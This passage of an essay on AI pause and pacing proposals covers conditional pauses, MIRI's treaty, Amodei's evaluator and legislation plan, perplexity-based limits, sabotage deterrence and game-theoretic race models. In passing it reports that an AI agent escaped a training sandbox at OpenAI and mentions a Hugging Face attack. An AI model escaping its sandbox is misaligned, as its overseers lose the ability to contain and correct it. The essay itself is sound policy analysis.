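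*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that a mutual pause including governments was still his first choice, and a pause among the most careful companies his second. Alexander accepted that the companies might fail to agree. Mowshowitz considers the low odds of a global pause Alexander's best point, but doubts that modest unilateral steps would harm Plan C much. He also thinks resignations clearly help raise the alarm. Coxon's departure from Anthropic supports this view, since within a week four leading laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, although none had agreed to stop.

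### Irving's conditional pause

Alexander also wrote *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint about Alexander in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause, in which a company stops for good and its staff leave.

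Under Irving's plan, a leading company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making models more capable. It moves the staff to alignment and to improving its products. If the pause does not lead others to follow, it resumes training. In the meantime it keeps its researchers and its income, so it can still take part in something like Plan C if the attempt fails.

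Irving says a pause by one company would be much easier to start than a coordinated one, because the company can define the pause to suit itself. It knows which of its teams train frontier models and can stop those without disrupting the rest. In a coordinated deal, companies with different structures would have to agree on one definition before any of them stopped. Irving would leave that agreement until later and have the company adapt its rules as others joined. In an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded in June, he also estimated that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders would have to be persuaded. But he added that the company heads "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

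Irving and Alexander also disagree about which promise is easier to obtain. Irving argues that a company would not agree more readily to stop under certain conditions than simply to stop, because a conditional promise obliges it to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies seldom do. He is probably right, but his own plan runs into the same difficulty later, when someone has to judge whether enough competitors have also stopped. A company whose investors expect growth will be quick to decide that they have not. A deadline and a test that outsiders can apply, both published in advance, would help.

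In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland writes that his group, the AI Futures Project, would pause American AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks a purely domestic slowdown cannot be enough, because making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

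A pause of this kind is persuasive partly because it costs American companies money. Chinese state media dismissed September's calls for a slowdown as a containment strategy, but would find it harder to dismiss a costly halt that way. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add that a pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. Anthropic's account of how Chinese laboratories have kept up supports this. However, the effect would fade as Chinese companies caught up, and after that China's progress would depend on its own research.

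The hardest part is setting the deadline. If Scher and colleagues are correct that China could catch up in about six months, an American pause of a year would give Beijing a reason to wait until it had caught up, and then either agree to a halt on equal terms or continue development. A pause of three months would preserve roughly half the lead, but nobody could negotiate a treaty with inspections in that time. In three months, Washington could reasonably ask only for a matching pause, visible enough to justify extending its own during talks.

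### War and world government

Critics of a mutual halt object that someone would have to enforce it everywhere. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* warned that a world government strong enough to do so would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. MIRI's treaty does not create a world government, since each member would police its own territory, but it does allow for the use of force. Members could probably get a small country that imports all its chips to comply by cutting off the supply. But an attack on China or the United States could lead to nuclear war, so between those two the treaty depends on each continuing to prefer the halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and leaving the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

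A halt therefore carries a real danger of war, but if Katzke and Futerman are right, so does a race. A halt gives each side less reason to attack, provided it can see the other complying.

Hodak's fear of a surveillance state is harder to answer. The limit of 16 chips would leave home computers alone, but only as long as the research ban held, and that ban is the most intrusive part of the treaty. Governments would interview and gather intelligence on the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues reply that on the present course between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, with little public oversight. Their reply assumes somebody would control it, which they think unlikely, but it is a fair answer to anyone who expects control to succeed.

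### The benefits a halt would forgo

AI is already producing benefits. Buterin notes that in 2024 people were discussing chatbots. In 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If MIRI's treaty had taken effect when it was published in November 2025, AI probably would not have produced that proof.

Irving replies that people have barely begun to use the models they have. He told Reed that if all new training stopped, existing models would still produce an "enormous ongoing wave of economic growth", and that people would keep learning to use them better for ten years. He conceded that stronger models would do more. MIRI's treaty also exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

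A related fear is that a pause would never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that some moratoriums, like the one scientists observed in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms, ended quickly, while others became permanent law. A blog post by wolajacy (2026), *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on sustained investment, which would be difficult to restore once investors had been scared off. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, finds this implausible in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She compares it to a man on fire refusing water in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people will want to restart it. Her argument is stronger for a pause with a fixed end than for MIRI's treaty, under which training could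 resume only after researchers and governments had agreed that it was safe.

### Acting on an uncertain risk

Leaders may also find the danger too uncertain to justify such a large sacrifice. Decker thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics without ties to AI companies. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. These estimates are opinions, but Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

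Waiting for better evidence is risky because no one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If a halt begins after someone has trained such a model, it has to control the model's use as well as training, which requires more intrusive inspections. Governments therefore have a good reason to prepare early, though this does not establish which year is early enough.

Leaders who agreed to limit nuclear weapons had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, and Trump still says that the things people fear from AI won't happen. Few governments would accept decades of restrictions with so little evidence of danger. They would need much less conviction to accept a conditional pause of a few months, because their losses would be limited if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

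## The case for limits short of a pause

Most of the large American AI companies now accept that rivalry with China rules out a complete halt, but think it leaves room to slow down, cap how capable models become or ban particular uses. Amodei has set out the fullest version of this position, though he came to it late. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones slowed down, and that nobody could make them stop.

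By September, Amodei's view of China had hardly changed, but he had become more worried about the danger. He also saw a use for extra time that he had not seen in 2023, because researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from today's models. He thinks another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment.

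### Amodei's three steps

His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors and had begun working with evaluators by November.

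The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Antitrust law is an obvious obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can face prosecution.

Only the last step, coordination with authoritarian governments, needs Beijing's consent. Embedded evaluators would be useful even without a rivalry with China, because they might notice a misbehaving swarm of AI agents before it attacked anyone. They also would not slow a company down much.

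Democracies can coordinate a slowdown without China's consent, but how long they can sustain it depends on China's progress. Amodei wants an extra year or two, yet America's lead may be only about six months. If democracies alone slowed down for a year or two, they would probably lose the lead before the slowdown ended.

This is one reason Amodei pairs talks with chip controls. He wrote in November that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He had argued in January that if autocracies cannot get enough chips, democracies gain a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. In Anthropic's favoured scenario for 2028, tighter controls extend the American lead to 12 to 24 months, which is about as much time as he wants to gain.

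The controls might also lead Beijing to negotiate. Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to obtain a mutual deal. But the chip controls would give Beijing no reason to sign if Washington meant to keep them regardless. Amodei's talk of "holding the line" suggests that he would keep them, in which case they do more for coordination among democracies than for coordination with China.

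### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei asked for legislation based on five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must submit to testing and auditing.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building its own successors.
5. Companies must pace the frontier as a whole.

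Anthropic had published detailed rules on risk assessment and testing in June, alongside an earlier essay by Amodei. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. The agency could block a model or withdraw it from the market. MIRI's treaty would ban training altogether at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Anthropic's threshold, so it would forbid the training runs that Anthropic would have outsiders inspect.

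Congress could enact all five principles without China's agreement. Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would cost companies money and might delay each release by some weeks, which would hardly threaten a lead of several months. Speed limits and pacing are meant to delay more capable models, so competition with China is a serious argument against those two principles but a weak one against the first three.

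The argument from rivalry is even weaker against some bans on particular uses. In June Amodei also called for a ban on using autonomous weapons inside the United States. Such a ban would protect Americans from their own government without taking drones away from the forces facing China. The understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons also limited a particular use. Rules against autonomous weapons on the battlefield are harder for either army to accept, because these weapons have an advantage when signals are jammed.

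### The petition

Amodei took the phrase "pace the frontier" from the petition that AI workers addressed to Washington in July. The Star's *More than 1,100 AI workers call for US to pace tech growth* (2026) reports that the first signatories came from nearly a dozen firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people had signed by the following day, including senior executives.

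A petition by AI company employees, quoted in Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, asks the American government to support international work on the technical means and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Rivalry with China is a poor reason to refuse, because America would lose none of its lead by working out how to inspect a data centre or measure a model's abilities. This work would also give both governments something to build on if a crisis later persuaded them to slow down.

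The modest request also made the petition easy for companies to support. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *1,200 AI workers call for a slowdown* (2026). The lead sponsors of three state laws on AI safety went further in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on 4 September. They called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to keep working together until progress on safety had overtaken progress on capabilities.

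Amodei's essay and the endorsements from his competitors came eight days later. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, lists Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of them with chips, had publicly opposed slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

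### A limit measured by perplexity

None of them had said how to measure the pace. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a score of how well a language model predicts text (lower is better). In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To score the model, researchers give it text it has never seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that came next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens each time. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99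 on a sample of OpenAI's own source code, which is a perplexity of about 2.7.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods of building AI only harness the intelligence a model acquires by learning to predict. If so, a limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute, because it would apply to a better-pretrained model however little compute that model had used. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, has to restrict research as well as training.

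On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman also said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They had been more fatalistic in 2023, when they and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

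OpenAI gives a competitive reason for wanting shared limits. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman want rules that would spare a cautious company that disadvantage. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so the proposal does not yet restrain anyone. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is too harsh on a first draft.

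Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and training rewards the attempts that succeed. This omission is large, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart.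 If laboratories had capped perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025.

As Lorica notes, Anthropic points out that a cap would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue. Among open-weight models with equal perplexity, capability rose at 52% of the rate at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at best cut the speed of progress by about half. That would be a substantial slowdown and enough for pacing, but it would not achieve what Altman and Brockman want, which is to keep AI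 below a chosen level of ability.

Companies might also game a perplexity limit, because the score depends on the test text and on how a company divides text into tokens. A company that chose its own test could pick text that its model predicted badly and so appear to comply. Evaluators embedded in San Francisco companies could prevent this by giving every model the same secret test. They would need the same access to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek in Hangzhou, because satellites cannot measure a model's loss. For now, perplexity is better suited to an agreement among American companies than to a treaty with China.

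### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a limit that would need no agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival build an AI system able to dominate it. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

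The sabotage would escalate in stages. A government would first spy on its rival's AI projects. If it found a bid for dominance, it would try covert sabotage, for example by tampering with a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb them. Each government would expect its rival to respond this way, so neither would make a bid for dominance. To keep this balance stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want enough openness about ordinary AI work to keep a rival from attacking it by mistake.

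The proposal avoids premise 3, because a government that can wreck its rival's project does not need to trust the rival's promises. Premise 4 becomes more important, because spies would have to do the job of treaty inspectors early enough for the government to act.

Critics doubt that they could, because an AI project is harder to see and to stop than a missile silo. Satellites can count silos, which don't move. Satellites can also find a data centre, but their images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a weather model or a superintelligence, and the decisive advance might be an algorithm known to only a few researchers. Even a successful strike might achieve little if the developer had copied the model elsewhere and had other chips to continue the work.

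The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate, so neither side has to act while peace holds. A government would have to order sabotage based on a guess about what its rival was about to achieve. If it guessed wrong, it could attack a nuclear power without provocation or wait too long. If AI took over AI research and advanced as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, the government might have a few weeks to decide.

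Supporters can answer that sabotage only has to delay a project, and that the largest training runs still need data centres too big to hide. British tests on the Zero Energy network suggest that the means of attack have also improved since 2025, though defenders can use the same models. These points are fair for a large national project, but they do not apply to an accident like the one at OpenAI, where no foreign government would have seen a bid for dominance to deter. Deterrence would also fail when the stakes were highest if a leader believed that the rival was bluffing or that a secret project was safe from attack.

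### A gift to China, or too little without it

Opponents of pacing argue that any American slowdown helps China, which is a good objection to a cap that binds American companies for longer than their lead lasts. Amodei says that pacing would gain time without giving up the lead, but that is true only if chip controls work much better than they have so far or China slows down as well. A shorter or milder slowdown is easier to defend, partly because Chinese companies that distil American models would have less to copy.

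People who want stricter limits object that a coalition of democracies cannot govern a global risk. A system that escaped from a laboratory in Shenzhen would spread across the same internet as one that escaped in San Francisco. The Decoder describes Amodei's coalition as like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies through supply chains and export controls. That leaves out China, whose cooperation they most need.

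The best reply is that American companies build the most capable models, so a coalition would cover the systems most likely to become dangerous first. Limits that had worked for a year at home would also give negotiators something concrete to offer. But this protection would last only until Chinese laboratories caught up to the level at which the coalition had slowed down. The coalition would then have to get Beijing's agreement or speed up again. Amodei allows for this by saying that his steps don't have to happen strictly in order. Talks with Beijing may take years, so they should probably begin before the democracies agree among themselves.

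### Who sets the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is sincere but objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

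Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth of that while working beside its staff would eventually apply to join them, but they would not be independent if Anthropic's backers matched the staff's pay. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this, since it embarrassed OpenAI, but METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI had chosen to hand over.

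Karpf wrote in September, before Amodei asked for a law based on his five principles. The rules Anthropic proposed in June had already partly answered the objection. They would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. False statements would bring civil penalties. These rules would make evaluators much more like bank supervisors, but only if Congress passed them. Until then, Anthropic can end its evaluators' access at any time, and a foreign government has little reason to treat a company's promise to slow down as a commitment by the United States.

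## Whether the rivalry has the structure the argument assumes

"They will not stop, so we cannot" is a claim about incentives. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make it exact. Suppose that two countries each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to pause or to race. Each then receives one of four payoffs, which game theorists label T, R, P and S:

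- T (temptation): it races while the other pauses.
- R (reward): both pause.
- P (punishment): both race.
- S (sucker's payoff): it pauses while the other races.

If the rivalry between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had paused. Suppose a country scores 5 if it races while its rival pauses, 3 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses while its rival races. Racing scores higher either way, so both countries race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised the game in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and betraying the other is likewise better for each, whatever the other does.

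*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the common case for racing wrongly treats the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. One version of that case quoted in the post ends, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a country would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, because racing alone is worth 5 to it and a mutual pause only 3. People often describe the dilemma as a fear of stopping first, but the race does not depend on that fear. Premise 2, that China will not stop if America does, therefore amounts to saying that T is greater than R for China. Saying "we would like to stop, but we can't" also implies that a mutual pause is better than a mutual race, so R is greater than P. Someone who thinks a mutual pause would be worse than a race, as Max Hodak seems to, is not in a prisoner's dilemma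 and would turn down even an agreement that nobody could break.

People can also easily overlook one of the four outcomes. The political scientist Robert Jervis gives an example in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It favoured building, but it left out the possibility that neither would build. Bessent's remarks in September likewise left out a mutual halt.

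### A disaster that both sides share

The payoffs so far leave out the danger that makes people want a pause. Suppose that racing can end in a disaster, such as a loss of control over AI, which costs each country D no matter who caused it. The chance of disaster is p if one country races and q if both do. With D = 20, p = 0.15 and q = 0.18, the payoffs change as follows:

| Outcome for one country | Before | Expected loss from disaster | After |
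|---|---|---|---|
| T: races while the other pauses | 5 | 0.15 × 20 = 3 | 2 |
| R: both pause | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| P: both race | 1 | 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 | −2.6 |
| S: pauses while the other races | 0 | 0.15 × 20 = 3 | −3 |

Each country's best choice now depends on what its rival does. If the rival pauses, pausing has a payoff of 3 and racing only 2. If the rival races, racing is slightly less bad than pausing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts but lose it if one runs after a rabbit. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable outcomes. Each country likes the mutual pause best and would race only if it expected the other to.

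These numbers are illustrative, and the main dispute is over p, q and D. With the same T and R, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that has paused once p × D exceeds 2. If D is 20, the chance of disaster must be above 10%, which is about what Evan Hubinger expects within a decade. If someone counts human extinction as a loss of 1,000, the chance need only be above 0.2%. Trump dismisses the danger, which puts p near zero, so he still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

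Whether a country should stop alone depends on the difference between p and q. If q were above 0.20 in this example, joining a race would add more danger than it was worth, and each country would do best to pause whatever its rival did. If q were below p, joining would make everyone safer. Scott Alexander's Plan C, in which careful companies stay in the race, depends on something like this second case, and much of his disagreement with people who want to stop unilaterally is about the difference between p and q.

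Both governments also have to see the danger. If either Washington or Beijing doubts it, that government will race anyway, and the other, knowing this, does best to race too, even if it believes the danger is real.

### Formal versions

Abraham and colleagues work with a similar pair of games. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B, and if either accelerated, both pay a cost c. Let x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

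(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a coordination game, with the two stable outcomes of the stag hunt, when the inequality runs the other way. If winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and the slower country has a 30% chance, the left side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A shared cost above 1.6 is then enough to make mutual restraint stable. But the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so in this model it never pays to slow down alone.

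Roussel and colleagues make the danger depend on the winner. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and one that paused never does. A country that pauses while its rival races may still win, and would then prevent the catastrophe. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

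- If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above that, each pauses even if the other races.

When one country is far ahead, the formulas differ for the leader and the laggard. The leader loses little by pausing because it will probably win anyway. The laggard's best hope is to race while the leader is being careful, and it will pause only if it thinks the catastrophe would be about four times as bad as winning is good. This is a problem for Anthropic's plan to bargain with Beijing from a commanding lead, because that lead might make America readier to stop and China less so. Inspections would help by taking away the laggard's chance to race in secret.

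Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear the catastrophe. They point to expert warnings, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up from 2023. Most of this evidence comes from democracies and from Biden's presidency, so it is a poor guide to what Xi or Trump believes.

Katzke and Futerman also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the rivalry, in favor of the stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They add that when a state's survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states can change the ranking of the payoffs. Sanctions would therefore not make a pause workable if the rivals were in a prisoner's dilemma over survival. A treaty is easier to sustain in a stag hunt, because each side only needs to be convinced that the other has stopped.

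### How much trust a pause would need

Two countries in a stag hunt may still end up racing. Let r be the probability one country assigns to its rival pausing. With the payoffs in the table, its expected payoff is 3r − 3(1 − r) from pausing and 2r − 2.6(1 − r) from racing, so pausing is better once r passes 2/7, or about 29%. If being left behind is much worse, with S at −10 before the disaster is counted and −13 after, the country has to be about 91% sure that its rival will pause, even though a mutual pause is still its first choice.

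Premise 5, that falling behind is worse than the risks of continuing, matters most here. Jervis thought that the harm a state would suffer if exploited did more than anything else to keep states from cooperating. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. A short conditional pause is attractive because America would lose only part of its lead if China refused to join, so America can pause on fairly weak evidence that Beijing will follow.

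Jervis also described the security dilemma, in which states that want only safety can end up threatening each other, because the steps one takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. With AI, the two kinds of preparation are hard to tell apart because so much of the technology is dual-use, and for now defence does not seem to have the advantage either. Rules that keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions are easier to accept, since a state that obeys them is hardly more exposed to attack.

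He also points out that no government can bind its successors, so even a rival that sincerely wants a pause today may want something else in five years.

### When the choice comes round again

Rivals usually face the same choice many times, and this can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each country pauses until it catches the other cheating, and after that races for ever. Cheating goes unnoticed for L rounds. A country that keeps the deal receives R in every round, while a cheat receives T for L rounds and P from then on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with this one. Keeping the deal is then worth

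R / (1 − δ)

and cheating is worth

[T(1 − δ^L) + P δ^L] / (1 − δ).

The first is at least as large as the second when

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the original payoffs and no disaster, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. δ must then be at least 0.5 if the rival notices cheating after one round, about 0.79 if it takes three rounds, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve. Slower detection requires more patience, but a fairly patient government would keep the deal even if cheating took a year to discover. How long detection would take in practice depends on the methods of inspection.

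The calculation fails if a short lead can win permanently. It assumes that a country that catches its rival cheating can respond by racing, which cuts the rival's payoff from 5 to 1. If a few months of secret work produced an irreversible advantage, the cheat would keep receiving 5 in every later round, against 3 for honesty. A more patient government would then have even more reason to cheat, because it would care more about those later rounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast implies something close to this. The shared disaster, by contrast, makes the deal easier to keep. With the payoffs in the table, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that has paused, so the deal needs no threat of punishment.

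Abraham and colleagues add the chance that AGI arrives in any given round and ends the game. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, these returns matter most, and restraint can last if the countries earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate. If AGI may arrive in the next round, the threat of later punishment is weak. A deal is therefore easier to keep when AGI seems far off, but governments also see the least need for one then.

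In theory, cooperation also breaks down if both sides know which round is the last. Each would cheat in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. A six-month pause has a known end, but the relationship between Washington and Beijing doesn't, so cooperation need not break down this way.

### What racers know about each other

Other models address how dangerous a race would be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a level of capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success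 at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, so when e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, the risk of disaster rises with the enmity between teams (e) and falls as skill matters more relative to cutting corners on safety (μ). More information can also raise the risk. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Two teams that know they are level can each see that a small cut in safety might win the race. At lower enmity, knowing the rival's capability can reduce the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when it knows both. Extra competitors usually increase the risk. With e = 1, μ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, it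 rises from zero for two teams to 60% for five.

The teams in the model are already racing and have made no agreement, so this result may not count against inspections under an agreement, even though inspections might show two countries how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of an agreement. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was obeying the rules without revealing how good a country's unreleased models were. But if an agreement later collapsed, two governments that had learned they were level might race harder than before.

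In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance nearly guarantees victory, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety does more to raise the chance of winning. Knowing the rival's capability makes highly decisive races more dangerous but less decisive ones safer, partly because states that learn they are far behind compete less. In one simulation, the effect switches from safer to more dangerous at the level of decisiveness where a state that gave up half of all safety precautions would beat an equal rival that kept its own about 95% of the time.

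Premise 1 is that the AI race is decisive. If it is, each country has more to gain by cheating on a pause, but a race without a pause is also more likely to end in disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also suppose that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, citing evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. A democracy that faces such a rival cuts its own precautions too. In the worked example, China would return to the prisoner's dilemma if it rated the harm from a disaster below about 13 instead of 20. China's political system could therefore obstruct a pause even if Beijing kept every promise it made. The assumption is more plausible for an accident that kills thousands of civilians than for a loss of control that would also destroy the Communist Party.

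The race is even more dangerous if the loser's tests, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each country then benefits less from its own caution, so it is less careful. AI fits this description because a badly controlled system could escape from the second-best laboratory as well as from the best.

### The frustrated laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that gain knowledge over time. In each period, they can deploy a new technology or wait until they understand it better. The most powerful version available gives the best chance of winning and the highest risk of disaster. A country that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy safely. Stafford and colleagues assume that both countries would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

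A close race is safer than an uneven one in some conditions. If enmity is high and the side that is behind has good enough technology to have a real chance of winning, it gambles by deploying early. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can get the same performance at less risk. A side that is too far behind to win gives up, and so does one that doesn't much mind losing.

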